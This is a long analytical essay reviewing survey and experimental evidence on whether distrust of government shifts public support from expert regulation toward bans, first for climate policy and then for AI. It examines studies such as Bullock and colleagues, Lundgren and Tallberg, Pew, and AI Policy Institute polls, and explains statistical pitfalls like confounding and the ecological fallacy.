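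The most relevant comparison is *How do Europeans want to fight climate change* (Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin, 2025), which surveyed 6,119 people in Sweden, Spain, Germany and Poland about 16 policies. The study sorted the policies into taxes, subsidies, bans and regulations, and defined regulations as binding rules that allow an activity within limits. Regulations were generally the most popular type and taxes the least, with bans and subsidies in between.

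The survey measured political trust with nine questions about the honesty and competence of politicians. Trust was low, and the most common answer to whether politicians tell the truth was "Not at all". People with below-median trust were less supportive of almost every policy, whether a ban, a regulation or a tax. The differences were modest, and in separate models for each country, trust had no significant direct effect in Spain or Poland.

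Fairbrother and colleagues randomly varied whether a policy's description mentioned its cost, for example by saying that an efficiency standard would make a product more expensive. Trust made little difference to support when the description left out the cost. Mentioning it clearly reduced support among people with low trust but hardly changed support among those with high trust. This suggests that distrustful people care less about whether a policy is a ban than about whether they will have to pay for it. The exception was the proposed ban on fossil-fuel cars, where mentioning the cost made no difference, possibly because people already disliked the ban for other reasons.

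Nature reserves were another exception. Economic activity is banned in these areas, and keeping them as they are was the most popular of the 16 policies. The survey asked whether to relax this existing ban by allowing more economic activity, and people with low trust were more opposed than people with high trust. Distrust may therefore make people suspicious of any change the government proposes, which would reduce support for new bans but increase support for existing ones. The same suspicion could favour blocking a planned data centre, since building it would be a change. However, this interpretation rests on one survey item, and Fairbrother and colleagues suggest only that trusting people may be more willing to believe what advocates say about any policy.

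A meta-analysis of 51 articles, covering 119,465 people in 33 countries, finds a correlation of 0.23 between trust and support for climate taxes and laws, a category that includes bans. Trust on its own would then account for about 5% of the variation in support. Support is more strongly correlated with believing that a policy is fair (0.65) and that it will work (0.54). The correlation with trust varies widely by region, from 0.19 in Europe to more than 0.5 in Asia and Oceania. Nearly two thirds of the datasets are European, so the overall figure may be a poor guide to the United States.

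### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because some researchers made people choose between policies and others had them rate each one separately. In the European Social Survey, distrust of politicians reduced support for the fuel tax much more than support for the appliance ban. If respondents had been forced to choose between the two, the distrustful ones would probably have chosen the ban more often than the trusting ones, even though they liked it slightly less. Harring's result for fines and tax rewards could have arisen in the same way. His findings are therefore compatible with Kulin and Johansson Sevä's, and together they suggest that distrust slightly reduces the demand for restriction and shifts preferences away from policies that involve handing over money.

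The correlation also varies with the kind of trust. In the meta-analysis, it is 0.43 for trust in the institutions that carry out policy and 0.21 for trust in political institutions. Kulin and Johansson Sevä, however, found a slightly stronger effect for trust in politicians than for trust in impartial institutions. The two results do not measure quite the same thing, because the meta-analysis compares raw correlations from different studies, while Kulin and Johansson Sevä estimated the effect of each kind of trust with the other held fixed. Neither result shows how people feel about a specialist regulator, since the impartial institutions in the European data were only the courts and the police.

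People can also distrust politicians because they think them incompetent or because they think them dishonest. *Political trust and public support for climate policy in Europe* (2024) reports that people in Sweden, Germany, Spain and Poland who thought politicians were competent were generally more supportive of climate policy. Whether they thought politicians were honest made no such difference. This fits poorly with the theories of Aghion and colleagues and of Bellodi and colleagues, in which the problem is that officials or politicians take bribes. An AI agency may find it harder to convince people that it understands the technology than that its staff are honest.

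Harring's strongest result is about countries. A Bulgarian might prefer fines to tax rewards because Bulgaria's officials really are unreliable, however trusting that person is by nature. Two Americans who disagree about trusting the federal government both live under it, so the difference between Bulgaria and Finland is weak evidence about how the two Americans differ. The model also included only 28 countries, which differ in many ways besides the quality of their governments.

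### A tax is not an agency

None of these researchers asked people to choose between a ban and an expert agency that decides case by case. They mainly compared bans or fines with taxes or tax rewards, so their findings apply only partly to AI.

Tax rewards and licences for AI models both depend heavily on officials' discretion, which Harring expects people in badly governed countries to avoid. A citizen who thinks officials would hand out tax rewards to their friends could reasonably think the same about licences.

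But people seem to dislike taxes largely because they cost money. Fairbrother and colleagues found that a fossil-fuel tax was about as acceptable as other kinds of policy when they described it as coming with cuts to other taxes. An AI agency would not obviously burden most households unless it delayed products they wanted. Distrust might then reduce support for an agency much less than support for a tax, and the apparent advantage of bans among distrustful people could shrink or disappear.

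The same survey's comparison between bans and regulations is more relevant. Distrustful people were generally less supportive of both. But the regulations included rules like fuel efficiency standards for cars, which a regulator can check against a fixed number. An agency that judges whether an AI system is safe to release would need far more discretion, and people who accept a regulator that enforces fixed standards may still object to one with that much discretion.

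### Whether people who distrust politicians want experts

Rule by experts, which might appeal to people who distrust politicians, is popular in surveys. According to an LSE blog (2016), 83% of Poles and 84% of Romanians viewed decision-making by unelected experts favourably in 2015, and more than half of Americans called it a fairly or very good system.

*Who wants technocrats* (Chiru and Enyedi, 2022) uses a 2017 survey of 10,719 people in nine European and Latin American countries. Respondents said whether their country would be better governed if non-political experts replaced politicians as ministers, and whether experts should make political decisions. Support was strongest among people with authoritarian values and those who felt they had little influence on politics. Support was also higher among people who saw corruption as a major problem, though this link was weaker. None of the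 nine countries had a majority who rejected technocrats.

This is evidence that some people respond to bad politicians by wanting experts. Disaffection does not fully explain this, because people who were more active in civic life were also more favourable to experts, as were people who were more satisfied with democracy in some of the results. The online sample was younger and better educated than the general population.

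Other researchers have measured trust more directly. *Technocratic attitudes* (Bertsou and Pastorella, 2017) found that Europeans who distrusted representative institutions such as parliaments were more supportive of expert decision-making. *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (Bertsou and Caramani, 2020) used surveys in nine European countries to distinguish people with technocratic views from populists and from supporters of ordinary party politics. The technocratic group trusted political institutions more than the populists did but less than the supporters of party politics did, and was better educated than either group.

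People who distrust politicians therefore want different things. Moderate distrust seems to go with wanting experts in charge, while deeper distrust is more common among populists. If this holds for AI, an independent agency could appeal to many people who distrust Congress, but not to the most distrustful.

These surveys asked about replacing ministers, which is a much bigger change than setting up a regulator. People may also find it easier to like experts in the abstract than an actual agency whose director the president appointed. The surveys did not ask about bans, so they do not show whether people who want experts would choose an agency over a ban.

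### When trust follows from people's views

The discussion so far has assumed that trust shapes opinions about policy. *Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) tested this assumption on genetically modified (GM) food, using three sets of British survey data, and found that trust in the regulators looked more like a sign that people accepted GM food than a reason why they did. The data best fitted an account in which people's general feeling about GM food, good or bad, shapes their views of its risks, benefits and regulators. They fitted less well with the account in which trust in the regulators leads people to see GM food as less risky and more beneficial, and so to accept it.

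The same could happen with AI, since someone who strongly dislikes it may distrust any agency with the power to approve it. A pollster would then find that people who distrust AI regulators are more likely to support a ban, even though making the regulators more trustworthy would change few minds. This problem is more serious for studies of trust in the regulator than for those of general trust in government, because opinions about AI play only a small part in what most people think about government.

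Policy views may also affect general trust in government. Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues, in *Externalities and Distrust*, propose a theory in which regulation itself creates distrust. People disagree about how serious a problem is, and those who worry about it most blame the government for rules they consider too lenient. By the same reasoning, a person who wants AI tightly restricted could come to distrust Washington because it has done so little.

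Following people over time helps with this problem because researchers can see whether someone's policy views change when their trust does. In *Political Trust and Redistribution Preferences*, Devine did this with 19 years of Swiss data, also ran experiments in Britain, and found that trust had a negligible effect on how much redistribution people wanted. Redistribution is a long-standing issue on which many people have firm opinions. Views on AI policy are newer and might be easier to change, so this result does not rule out an effect there.

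The direction of the correlation can also depend on the government's own position. Poland's governing party opposed several European climate policies when Fairbrother and colleagues ran their survey in 2021, and Poles who trusted politicians supported some of these policies less. In the other three countries, where political leaders generally spoke well of such policies, people with more trust tended to support them more. Americans who trust President Trump's government may likewise be less likely to support an AI ban because they follow its lead.

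## Surveys that measure both trust and views on AI policy

The environmental policies in the last set of surveys differed mainly in who would pay for them, so the results are hard to apply to AI. A few surveys have covered AI directly. The most detailed one measured trust in governments, trust in AI companies and support for several bans in the same people. Americans who distrusted governments supported banning advanced AI more than those who trusted them did. But among people with equal trust in AI itself, those who distrusted governments were slightly less supportive.

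### Slowdowns and bans in the United States

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of 1,099 American adults. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the survey between May and July 2023. The sample closely matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, education, income and region.

Respondents rated six policy statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three measured support for slowing AI down. One was about "public campaigns to slow down AI development", and the other two expressed support for and opposition to "government regulation that slows down AI development", with the opposition statement reverse-scored. The remaining three measured support for bans. One was "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and the others proposed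 global bans on data centres big enough to train such systems and on developing sentient AI.

Average support was 4.79 for slowdowns and 4.71 for bans, both above the midpoint of 4. According to *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the institute's surveys, 63% of Americans supported the ban on smarter-than-human AI.

Bullock and colleagues call slowdowns softer regulation and bans stronger regulation, which distinguishes policies by severity rather than by how much discretion officials have. Regulation that slows AI development could mean either an agency that reviews each new model or a moratorium. None of the six statements described an agency that permits AI systems under conditions, so the survey can only partly show whether distrust moves people from agency regulation towards bans.

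The measure of trust in government is also unusual because it averaged three questions, only one of which used the word "trust". In that question, respondents read that AI systems "include many different parts" and rated how much they trusted several of these parts, including governments. The other two asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules effectively. Answers to the trust question averaged 3.09 out of 7 and answers to the other two averaged about 4.8, so Americans apparently thought governments could regulate AI but did not trust them much.

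The measure of trust in AI companies combined a similar rating with two questions, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits and whether AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that 23% of Americans said yes to the first and 27% to the second. The measure of trust in AI covered chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing systems. The measure of perceived risk was based on how likely respondents thought AI was to cause human extinction or to harm them, other Americans or future generations.

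Bullock and colleagues then predicted support for slowdowns and for bans from these measures, adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity, income, education, ideology and exposure to AI. The standardised coefficients were:

| Predictor | Slowdown | Ban | Slowdown, adjusting for risk | Ban, adjusting for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (all three questions) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
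| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | not included | 0.49 | 0.59 |

People who trusted governments more were more supportive of slowdowns and bans, contrary to the popular claim. People who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowdowns and, to a lesser extent, bans. This fits Pitlik and Kouba's finding that people who trust companies want less intervention.

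Perceived risk predicts support much better than any kind of trust does. Demographics, ideology and exposure to AI explained 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding the three trust measures raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. Someone's support for a ban is therefore weak evidence about their trust in government.

### Trusting a government or thinking it powerful

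Bullock and colleagues worried that their measure of trust in government might partly measure something else, so they repeated the analysis with only the question that mentions trust. The coefficients for slowdowns and bans both fell to 0.09 but were still statistically significant, though not by much.

More than half of the original effect therefore depended on the two questions about power. People who think governments can enforce rules on AI are more supportive of those rules, whether or not they trust governments more generally. Kulin and Johansson Sevä's results on trust in courts and police suggested a similar pattern for climate laws.

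Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey shows them. All three ban statements had agree-or-disagree answers, as did one of the questions about power, so people with this habit would seem both to think governments powerful and to support bans. The trust question used a sliding scale from "not at all" to "very much", so this habit should affect it less. The 0.09 figure is probably the better estimate of the effect of trust itself.

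### Does distrust favour the ban over the slowdown?

The coefficients in each pair are almost equal, so there is no sign that trust in government changes which policy people prefer. The example below converts them into points on the seven-point scales, using the spread of answers to each measure. A person one standard deviation higher on the three-question measure scores about 0.36 points higher on slowdowns and 0.33 points higher on bans. The gap between the two policies changes by only 0.03 points, or by less than 0.01 points with the single trust question.

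The difference between the coefficients of 0.23 and 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.03, estimated roughly from the published statistics, so it is about the size one would expect from chance alone.

The same calculation gives a clearer result for trust in companies. The coefficients are −0.27 for slowdowns and −0.11 for bans, a difference of 0.16, which is about four times the standard error. Americans who distrust AI companies tend to support both policies more, but distrust increases support for slowdowns more than for bans. One possible reason is that the slowdown statements concern what companies are already doing, while the bans mostly concern systems that do not exist yet.

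Perceived risk moves people the other way, with a coefficient of 0.59 for bans and 0.49 for slowdowns. The difference is about three times its standard error. People who think AI is very dangerous lean towards a ban, as one would expect if they think a mistake would be catastrophic. In this survey of Americans, any push from a slowdown towards a ban comes from fear of AI rather than distrust of government.

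However, these comparisons do not show which policy respondents would choose, because respondents rated each policy separately and most who supported slowdowns also supported bans (the correlation is 0.64).

### Why the raw correlation has the opposite sign

The unadjusted correlation between the single trust question and support for bans is −0.20, meaning that people who distrust government tend to be more supportive of AI bans. The sign changes after adjustment because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI, and people who trust AI tend to oppose bans.

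Three correlations are enough to show how this works:

- trust in government and support for bans: −0.20
- trust in AI and support for bans: −0.38
- trust in government and trust in AI: 0.62

When a regression has two standardised predictors, the coefficient for the first one is

*b*₁ = (*r*₁ − *r*₂ × *r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two predictors' correlations with the outcome, and *r*₁₂ is the predictors' correlation with each other. The numerator is the first predictor's correlation with the outcome minus the part due to its overlap with the second. The denominator rescales the result because overlapping predictors have less separate variation.

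For trust in government, this gives (−0.20 + 0.38 × 0.62) / (1 − 0.62²), which is 0.036 / 0.616, or about +0.06. For trust in AI, swapping the two predictors gives (−0.38 + 0.20 × 0.62) / 0.616, or about −0.42.

Together, these two coefficients reproduce the original correlation. A person one standard deviation higher in trust in government is, on average, 0.62 standard deviations higher in trust in AI, which lowers their predicted support for bans by 0.62 × 0.42, or 0.26. Their trust in government itself raises predicted support by 0.06, for a net change of −0.20.

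Bullock and colleagues' estimate of 0.09 is slightly higher than 0.06 because they also adjusted for trust in companies and for demographics. Both estimates are small, which suggests that trust in government has little relationship with support for bans among people who trust AI equally, and that the large negative correlation in the raw data almost entirely reflects trust in AI.

Whether to adjust for trust in AI depends on why it is correlated with trust in government. If both reflect a general feeling about AI, like the one Poortinga and Pidgeon found towards GM food, the adjustment is right. But people might also trust AI because they trust the government to keep it safe. Distrust of government would then increase support for bans by making people trust AI less. In that case, the adjustment would remove a real effect, and the unadjusted −0.20 would be closer to the truth.

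Trust in government and trust in AI companies had a correlation of 0.68, probably in part because of the questionnaire's design. Respondents rated governments and companies one after the other as parts of AI systems, and some people give similar ratings to everything in a list. The correlation was only 0.44 in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, described below, which asked general questions about confidence in government and in technology companies.

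A survey taken at one moment cannot show which explanation is right, so the effect of distrust on how much restriction people want could have either sign. The result for relative preference depends less on the explanation, since distrustful Americans did not lean towards bans over slowdowns with or without the adjustment. In the raw data, trust in government correlates at −0.28 with support for slowdowns and −0.20 with support for bans, so distrustful people support both more, especially slowdowns. Applying the formula to slowdowns gives a coefficient for trust of about +0.01, compared with +0.06 for bans.

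### What has changed since 2023

The American results are best treated as a baseline, because the survey took place within a year of ChatGPT's release and under a Democratic president. Bullock and colleagues adjusted for ideology but not for party, and conservatives were somewhat more supportive of bans than liberals. Since then, Republicans have come to trust the federal government more and Democrats have come to trust it less. The raw correlation between trust and support for bans could therefore be quite different today, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

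The Sentience Institute repeated its main survey in late 2024 and found that 66% of Americans supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The researchers also put the same questions to a sample from Prolific, an online platform that many academics use to recruit participants, and found only 57% in favour.

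Respondents in the Prolific sample were more liberal, more educated and more familiar with AI, and they saw less risk in it. Adjusting for these traits did not reliably explain the differences in attitudes. Studies that rely on such samples may therefore understate support for bans, and reweighting the answers may not correct this.

This report covers levels of support and does not repeat the analysis of trust. In *2025 End of Year Summary*, Pauketat (2026) mentions another wave in 2025 and a supplement to it, but the trust findings she summarises are those from 2023.

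### Seven countries in late 2025

A newer and much larger survey found no clear relationship between trust in government and support for regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked people how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation", and how much confidence they had in their country's government.

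The average level of agreement was 5.28. After adjusting for country, demographics, ideology, knowledge of AI, perceived risk and trust in technology companies, people with high confidence in their government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low confidence. The margin of error is about −0.03 to 0.28, so the effect could be zero or slightly positive. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw mostly opportunity. As in the American survey, perceived risk mattered much more than trust.

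Trust in technology companies also had no significant relationship with support for regulation, and the estimate was slightly positive. This is a little surprising given Bullock and colleagues' result, but it may be because the statement is so mild. A person who trusts Google or OpenAI can agree that AI needs some regulation and still oppose a law that slows it down.

The statement that AI requires regulation has the same problem when used to measure how strict people want the rules to be. Someone who wants to abolish the industry would agree with it, and so would someone who wants labels on AI-generated images.

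Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment in the same survey. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied at random in purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), author (government authorities or technology firms) and scope (national or international).

Safety was the most important feature, making people 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Government authorship and international scope each added about 3 points. People preferred government rules to company rules in policing (by 4.6 points) and warfare (by 3.4 points), but showed no clear preference in the workplace.

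When Lundgren and Tallberg split respondents at the median level of confidence in their government, the more trusting half more strongly preferred government rule-making to company rule-making. This preference was weaker among people with high trust in technology companies, though they still slightly favoured government.

These splits were exploratory. Lundgren and Tallberg did not include trust in the main hypotheses they registered in advance, and they warn that they made many such comparisons. Differences between countries may also explain part of the result. Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government rule-making, and people in China usually report high confidence in their government. If Chinese respondents were overrepresented in the more trusting half, that half would have favoured government rules more strongly even if trust made no difference within any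 country.

The finding concerns who should write the rules, not whether to ban or pause AI, because all eight possible proposals were forms of regulation. Someone who distrusts both officials and companies might have wanted to stop the technology altogether, but still had to choose between them. The result therefore cannot show that distrust of government makes people prefer self-regulation to a ban.

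When companies were the only alternative to government, people who distrusted government were somewhat more inclined towards the companies, as Pitlik and Kouba's results suggested they might be. This is a reason to doubt that distrust of government always leads to demands for tighter control.

### How much people trust their own government to regulate AI

The American and seven-country surveys asked about governments as parts of AI systems and about confidence in government generally. Pollsters have also asked more specifically whether people trust their own country to regulate AI effectively.

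*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report on 25 countries, found that in the median country 55% of adults had some or a lot of trust and 32% had little or none. The share with at least some trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. It was 70% in Germany, 68% in the Netherlands, 41% in Japan, 37% in Italy, 36% in Brazil and 33% in Argentina.

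Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not. In Pew's poll six months later, only 17% trusted the federal government in general. The answer options differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that some Americans who have little faith in the government in general still expect it to manage this task.

dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field. That was the lowest share of any country in the comparison, where the average was 54%. Pew, by contrast, found five countries with lower trust than the United States. Which country comes last depends on which countries pollsters include and how they word the question.

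The broad regional pattern is also uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on several sources, including Pew, the polling company Ipsos and a global survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It describes Southeast Asian countries as the most trusting of their own governments on AI, and North America and Europe as more sceptical. But trust varies widely within Europe, as Pew's figures for Germany and the Netherlands show.

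Ipsos (2026) calls the United States an outlier for combining low trust in the government as a regulator with high nervousness about AI. But its American polling found that nearly everyone wanted the government to play some role in AI.

Poushter and colleagues also found that, in 19 of the countries they surveyed, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were more concerned than excited. In Greece, 51% of the excited group trusted their country to do so, compared with 16% of the concerned group. Answers to questions about trusting the government to regulate AI therefore partly reflect whether people like AI, and this same overlap reverses the sign in the American data.

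In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the country to regulate AI. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to do so.

Some people who distrust their own government may want a different regulator instead of a ban. In Greece, 38% trusted the European Union (EU) to regulate AI and 22% trusted Greece. In Nigeria, which has no say in EU law, 72% trusted the EU and 46% trusted Nigeria. These are shares of whole populations, so they do not prove that the people who distrust their own country are the ones who trust the EU.

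### Why country averages can mislead

Six countries are in both Lundgren and Tallberg's survey and Pew's, so trusting countries can be compared with distrustful ones, though this may not show what distrustful people want. In the last column of the table, a positive number means that people were more likely to choose a proposal if government authorities wrote the rules.

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI (Poushter and colleagues) | Agreement that AI requires regulation, 1–7 (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Preference for government over company rule-making, percentage points (Lundgren and Tallberg) |
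|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 4.77 | +1.6 (not significant) |
| Germany | 70% | 5.30 | +5.7 |
| South Africa | 64% | 5.07 | −3.0 (not significant) |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 5.54 | +5.2 |
| United States | 44% | 5.40 | +2.8 |
| Brazil | 36% | 5.28 | −2.6 |
| China | no figure | 5.59 | +10.5 |

Across the six countries with both figures, support for regulating AI tends to be higher where trust in the government's ability to regulate it is lower (a correlation of about −0.7). But when Lundgren and Tallberg compared individuals within the same country, people who trusted their government were no less supportive of regulation than people who did not.

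Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. A correlation between group averages may not hold among the people in those groups, because the groups differ in other ways. India, for example, is poorer and younger than Germany. Only 19% of Indians told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with half of Americans. With so few countries in the comparison, India alone accounts for most of the correlation, which shrinks to about −0.2 without it.

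People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher, and they attribute this to response style rather than real differences in opinion. An average of 5.59 in China and 5.28 in Brazil may therefore not mean that people in China want more regulation than people in Brazil.

The last column is no better a guide to the views of distrustful individuals. Brazil has low trust and a slight preference for company rules, which would fit the finding that distrustful people move towards companies. But South Africans trust their country more than Britons do and still did not favour government rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to private rule-making because their states are less well equipped to govern complex technology, which would make the explanation the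 quality of government rather than individual citizens' trust.

Patterns across countries and among individuals sometimes agree. Across Pew's 25 countries, the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI correlates at about −0.5 with trust in the country to regulate it, and within most countries concerned individuals are also less trusting. The country averages alone could not have shown the pattern among individuals.

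### Why the two main studies differ

Bullock and colleagues found that trust in government predicts support for restricting AI, while Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear effect on support for regulating it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the American effect was only 0.09 standard deviations with the single trust question, and Lundgren and Tallberg's margin of error includes a small positive effect. Their result does make an effect as large as 0.2 less plausible, but that larger estimate depended on the two questions about the government's power.

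The outcomes also differ. Trust in government could plausibly affect support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI, because supporting one involves relying on someone to enforce it across the world. It may not affect whether people agree that AI requires regulation, since agreeing commits them to very little.

The seven-country average may hide opposite effects, as Czeglédi's near-zero average did. If trusting people follow their government's lead on AI, trust will reduce support for restrictions where leaders promote fast development and increase it where leaders emphasise the dangers. Lundgren and Tallberg published one coefficient for trust in government across all seven countries, so their result is weak evidence about the United States in particular.

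Bullock and colleagues asked about bans, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked about general confidence in government. Neither study asked about both, or asked people to choose between a ban and an expert agency.

They also left open who would enforce the policies. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals mentioned only "government authorities", which could mean a respected scientific agency or a ministry run by a politician the respondent strongly dislikes. Bullock and colleagues' global bans would presumably need an international body, but the statements did not name one. An American who distrusts the federal government might feel quite differently about a ban enforced by foreign inspectors, a ban enforced by a federal agency, and a county board's refusal to allow a data centre nearby.

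## Experiments that change the options or the level of trust

In one American poll, support for halting advanced AI was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered. Surveys in which people rate each policy separately do not measure this effect, so they cannot show whether distrustful people would choose a ban over a regulator. Researchers can get closer to an answer by varying the alternatives to a ban, or by changing how much people trust the government and measuring whether their policy views change too. They have done each, but apparently never both in one experiment.

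### Support for a ban depends on the alternative

The two figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that researches and polls on advanced AI, described three approaches to regulation and had voters choose between two at a time.

Under "no regulation", AI developers would face no new requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", developers would have to adopt safety and security standards for their most advanced models, including measures to stop people using them to create bioweapons and to stop the models evading human control. The third approach, which the questionnaire labelled a ban, was a moratorium that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones,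 until research proved they would be safe.

The institute asked voters similar questions about data centres in their own community. The ban in these questions had no end date, and the guardrails applied to the AI systems rather than the buildings.

| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Moratorium or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or moratorium | 66% to 21% | 13% |
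| Local data centres: ban, or allow with no AI rules | 57% to 21% | 22% |
| Local data centres: allow with guardrails, or ban | 47% to 38% | 15% |
| Local data centres: allow with guardrails, or allow with no AI rules | 73% to 6% | 20% |

Support for the moratorium fell by 42 points, or two thirds, when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. Support for the local data centre ban fell by 19 points, or one third. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the same people answered both data centre questions, so at least a third of those who chose the ban over unregulated data centres abandoned it when the alternative was guardrails. The share could be higher, because anyone who switched to the ban would offset some of those who abandoned it.

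The institute concludes that "What voters oppose is data centers without rules." That seems true of some voters, but 38% still preferred the ban when the alternative came with rules. Guardrails on AI systems don't reduce a data centre's noise or its use of water and electricity, so residents who worry about those had no reason to change their answer. It is more surprising that so many people did. Some of them may have been objecting to AI more than to the building, or they may have liked the job protections, such as worker retraining, that the guardrails could include.

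### How the questions favoured guardrails

The wording probably helped the guardrails win. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives every question in full, and its description of the guardrails lists dangers they would address but mentions no costs and names no one to enforce them. A voter who expects a federal AI agency to fail would not learn from the question that such an agency might be involved. In the earlier example of a citizen choosing between an agency and a ban, this is like telling the citizen that the agency's chance of working, *p*, is close to 1.

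The institute says that most of its policy questions pair each option with its strongest objection. The questions in the table contain no objections, although several others in the poll do. In the published order, voters reached these questions after reading about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and after a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI. That order could have made the option of no regulation less attractive than if these questions had come first.

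The AI Policy Institute is not a neutral observer. *New Polling*, its release about its January 2026 surveys, includes a statement that voters "want lawmakers to act". The members of the public it surveyed came from opt-in online panels, which can differ from the population in their views on AI. The institute reports that the polling company YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023.

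Even a fairly worded forced choice does not show how strongly people feel, and it excludes combinations such as a moratorium that lasts until a regulator is ready, which Sanders and Casar propose. It can also make opinion look firmer than it is. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral. Many of the neutral respondents would presumably have picked a side if they had to.

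The changes in the table are still meaningful. The poll described the local ban identically in both pairings, so the 19-point fall must come from the alternative, or from voters having already seen the earlier question. But the poll only shows how voters react to guardrails that sound as if they will work, not how they would react to an actual agency.

### No measure of trust

The institute did not ask about trust in government. Its crosstabs divide voters by gender, party, race, education, age and 2024 vote, so they cannot show directly whether distrustful people were more attached to the bans.

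Party affiliation is the closest substitute for a measure of trust in government, but a poor one. In 2026 Democrats trusted the federal government less than Republicans did, so if distrust makes people doubt guardrails, Democrats should have been harder to persuade.

| Support for the restriction | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, against no regulation | 73% | 56% | 60% |
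| Moratorium, against guardrails | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| Local ban, against no AI rules | 63% | 49% | 59% |
| Local ban, against guardrails | 44% | 29% | 41% |

The moratorium lost roughly two thirds of its support in every group. The local ban lost 18 to 20 points in every group, which was about two fifths of its Republican supporters and about three tenths of its Democratic ones. This is at most a hint that Democrats were more attached to the local ban, and their reasons could be unrelated to trust, such as concern for the environment.

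Another of the institute's questions did name the federal government, asking whether it should set safety standards and check that companies meet them, or whether companies should do both themselves. Voters preferred the government by 62% to 24%. Among Democrats, 94% disapproved of President Trump's performance, yet 67% wanted the government to set the standards, compared with 61% of Republicans. Disapproval of the president evidently did not stop most Democrats from wanting federal rules while he ran the agencies that would write them, though disapproving of a president is not the same as distrusting the government.

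Education made a larger difference than party when voters chose between the moratorium and guardrails. Among voters without a college degree, 25% chose the moratorium, compared with 13% of those with one. The gap could reflect trust, but it could equally reflect fear of losing a job or less familiarity with AI.

### Supporting two policies does not show which one people prefer

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, published a survey that seems to show much stronger support for a halt. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe.

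Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support both. If exactly 73% supported regulation and 64% supported the pause, at least 37% must have supported both, because the two figures add up to 137%. If the overlap was exactly 37%, then 36% supported only regulation and 27% supported only the pause.

The result of a forced choice between regulation and the pause would depend on how the people who supported both would choose. Regulation would win by 73% to 27% if they all preferred it, and the pause would win by 64% to 36% if they all preferred that. The survey therefore can't show which option would win, and a larger overlap would widen the range of possible results.

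The moratorium in the AI Policy Institute's poll was almost the same policy as the Future of Life Institute's pause. Just under two thirds of Americans supported the pause on its own, and 63% of likely voters chose the moratorium over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over guardrails. The samples and wording differ, but the similarity of the first two figures suggests that many people who say they support a pause are comparing it with the present situation, in which they think there are hardly any rules.

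Other answers in the Future of Life Institute's survey also show how little we can learn from separate ratings. Regulating AI "like software" was more popular than the pause, although it sounds much milder. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach, so some must have supported both.

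*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Even with support this high, many of these supporters may also support a ban, and some may prefer one.

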